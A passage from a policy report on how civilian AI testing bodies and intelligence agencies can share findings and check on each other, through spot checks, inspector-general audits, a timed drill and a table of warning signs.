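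Walsh wrote about states, so applying the argument to two bodies within one government is an inference. Those bodies answer to the same president or prime minister, who can order them to cooperate. But Walsh notes that intelligence agencies rarely reveal full details of their sources, even to other agencies of their own government. The two bodies' interests can also differ. GCHQ might keep quiet about a software flaw it hopes to use, and UK AISI might play down a model's weakness to stay on good terms with the developer.

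Partners can reduce the temptation to cheat by limiting the agreement to subjects where their interests align and spelling out what each will share. They can also monitor each other, set penalties for cheating, or help reform each other's organisations. Walsh's main example of monitoring is the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers who gave the United States information on the Soviet bloc after 1945. American officials valued the information but doubted the group's loyalty, so the CIA attached staff to each of its departments, received all its reports and insisted on knowing who worked there. With Britain, whose interests were closer to their own, the Americans settled for much lighter checks, such as common security procedures. Walsh concedes that the United States could ask for more in Germany partly because it was occupying the country.

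No civilian AI body could put its staff in every department of the NSA, but a cleared tester could pick two of the agency's replies at random each quarter and read the reports behind them on the agency's premises. These spot checks would catch exaggeration and careless summaries but not withholding, because the tester could choose only from what the agency had already sent.

To detect withholding, a reviewer has to sample reports on AI misuse from the agency's own files and check whether the civilian body was told about each one. Inspectors general are well placed to do this. Until September 2025, the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information required the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments to report jointly every two years. The six include Commerce and Defense, so the review could cover both CAISI and the NSA. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance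 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, covers 2023 and 2024.

In the questionnaire for that review, the auditors asked Homeland Security how many indicators it had passed on and the other agencies how many they had received. They also asked for the reasons for any difference. Congress could ask the same audit offices to make this comparison for the AI liaison, which would give its divided committees one account to work from.

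### Timing a finding through the channel

Audits happen every year or two, but a drill can reveal a blockage in a day. Two organisers, one from each side, invent a test finding, for example that an unreleased model can take over a common type of water-pump controller. They choose a subject that the usual contact doesn't handle, so somebody has to find the right analyst. A tester then reports the finding through the urgent channel. Staff know that drills happen but not when, and the organisers step in before anyone warns an outside company. The times below are invented.

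| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The tester's manager approves the report | 3 hours |
| The agency's duty officer acknowledges it | 20 minutes |
| The right analyst reads it | 2 hours |
| The analyst drafts a reply | 1 hour |
| The agency's release office clears the reply | 19 hours |
| Total | 25 hours 20 minutes |

The agency would be pleased with this result, because it met the urgent channel's one-hour and four-hour limits and replied within a day of receiving the report. But the tester had the finding three hours before the agency started timing, and so waited more than a day for the reply. The drill should therefore start timing when the tester first has the finding.

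The two approvals took 22 hours, or 87% of the total, so hiring more analysts would hardly help. Without those waits, the tester would have had an answer in three hours and 20 minutes. The urgent channel shouldn't need the manager's approval, and the release office could approve a few standard replies in advance, such as "Treat this as serious and ring us on the secure line".

One drill may fall on an unusually good or bad day. Four a year, two in each direction and at least one at a weekend, would be more representative. Drills also can't show whether an agency would share an awkward secret, because nobody has a motive to hide an invented one. The spot checks and audits have to test that.

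### Warning signs

Most signs of trouble also have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to ask questions and not proof of failure.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings, but no test changes for a year | The agency brings only safe material, or the tests are already sound | Whether anyone recorded tests as "checked and confirmed" |
| Requests dwindle | Testers have given up, or now ask by telephone | Ask the people who used to send them |
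| One person or team supplies most of the material | Others see no benefit, or don't know the channel exists | What would remain if that person left |
| Answers arrive on time but testers don't use them | Staff write to meet the deadline, or remove too much detail | The testers' ratings of each answer |
| The agency's advice always favours dropping questions | The questions are poor, or the agency has an interest in the subject | Have a cleared reviewer read the reasons |
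| The civilian body learns of an agency's finding from the news | The contact list is out of date, or the agency held the finding back | When the agency first knew, and who decided |

A drop in requests is the easiest of these signs to overlook because it makes the other figures look better. If testers stop asking difficult questions, the share of requests answered rises and the average reply gets faster. The evaluator should therefore interview people who have stopped using the channel rather than rely on a survey. Most participants in CISA's programme ignored the survey they were sent.
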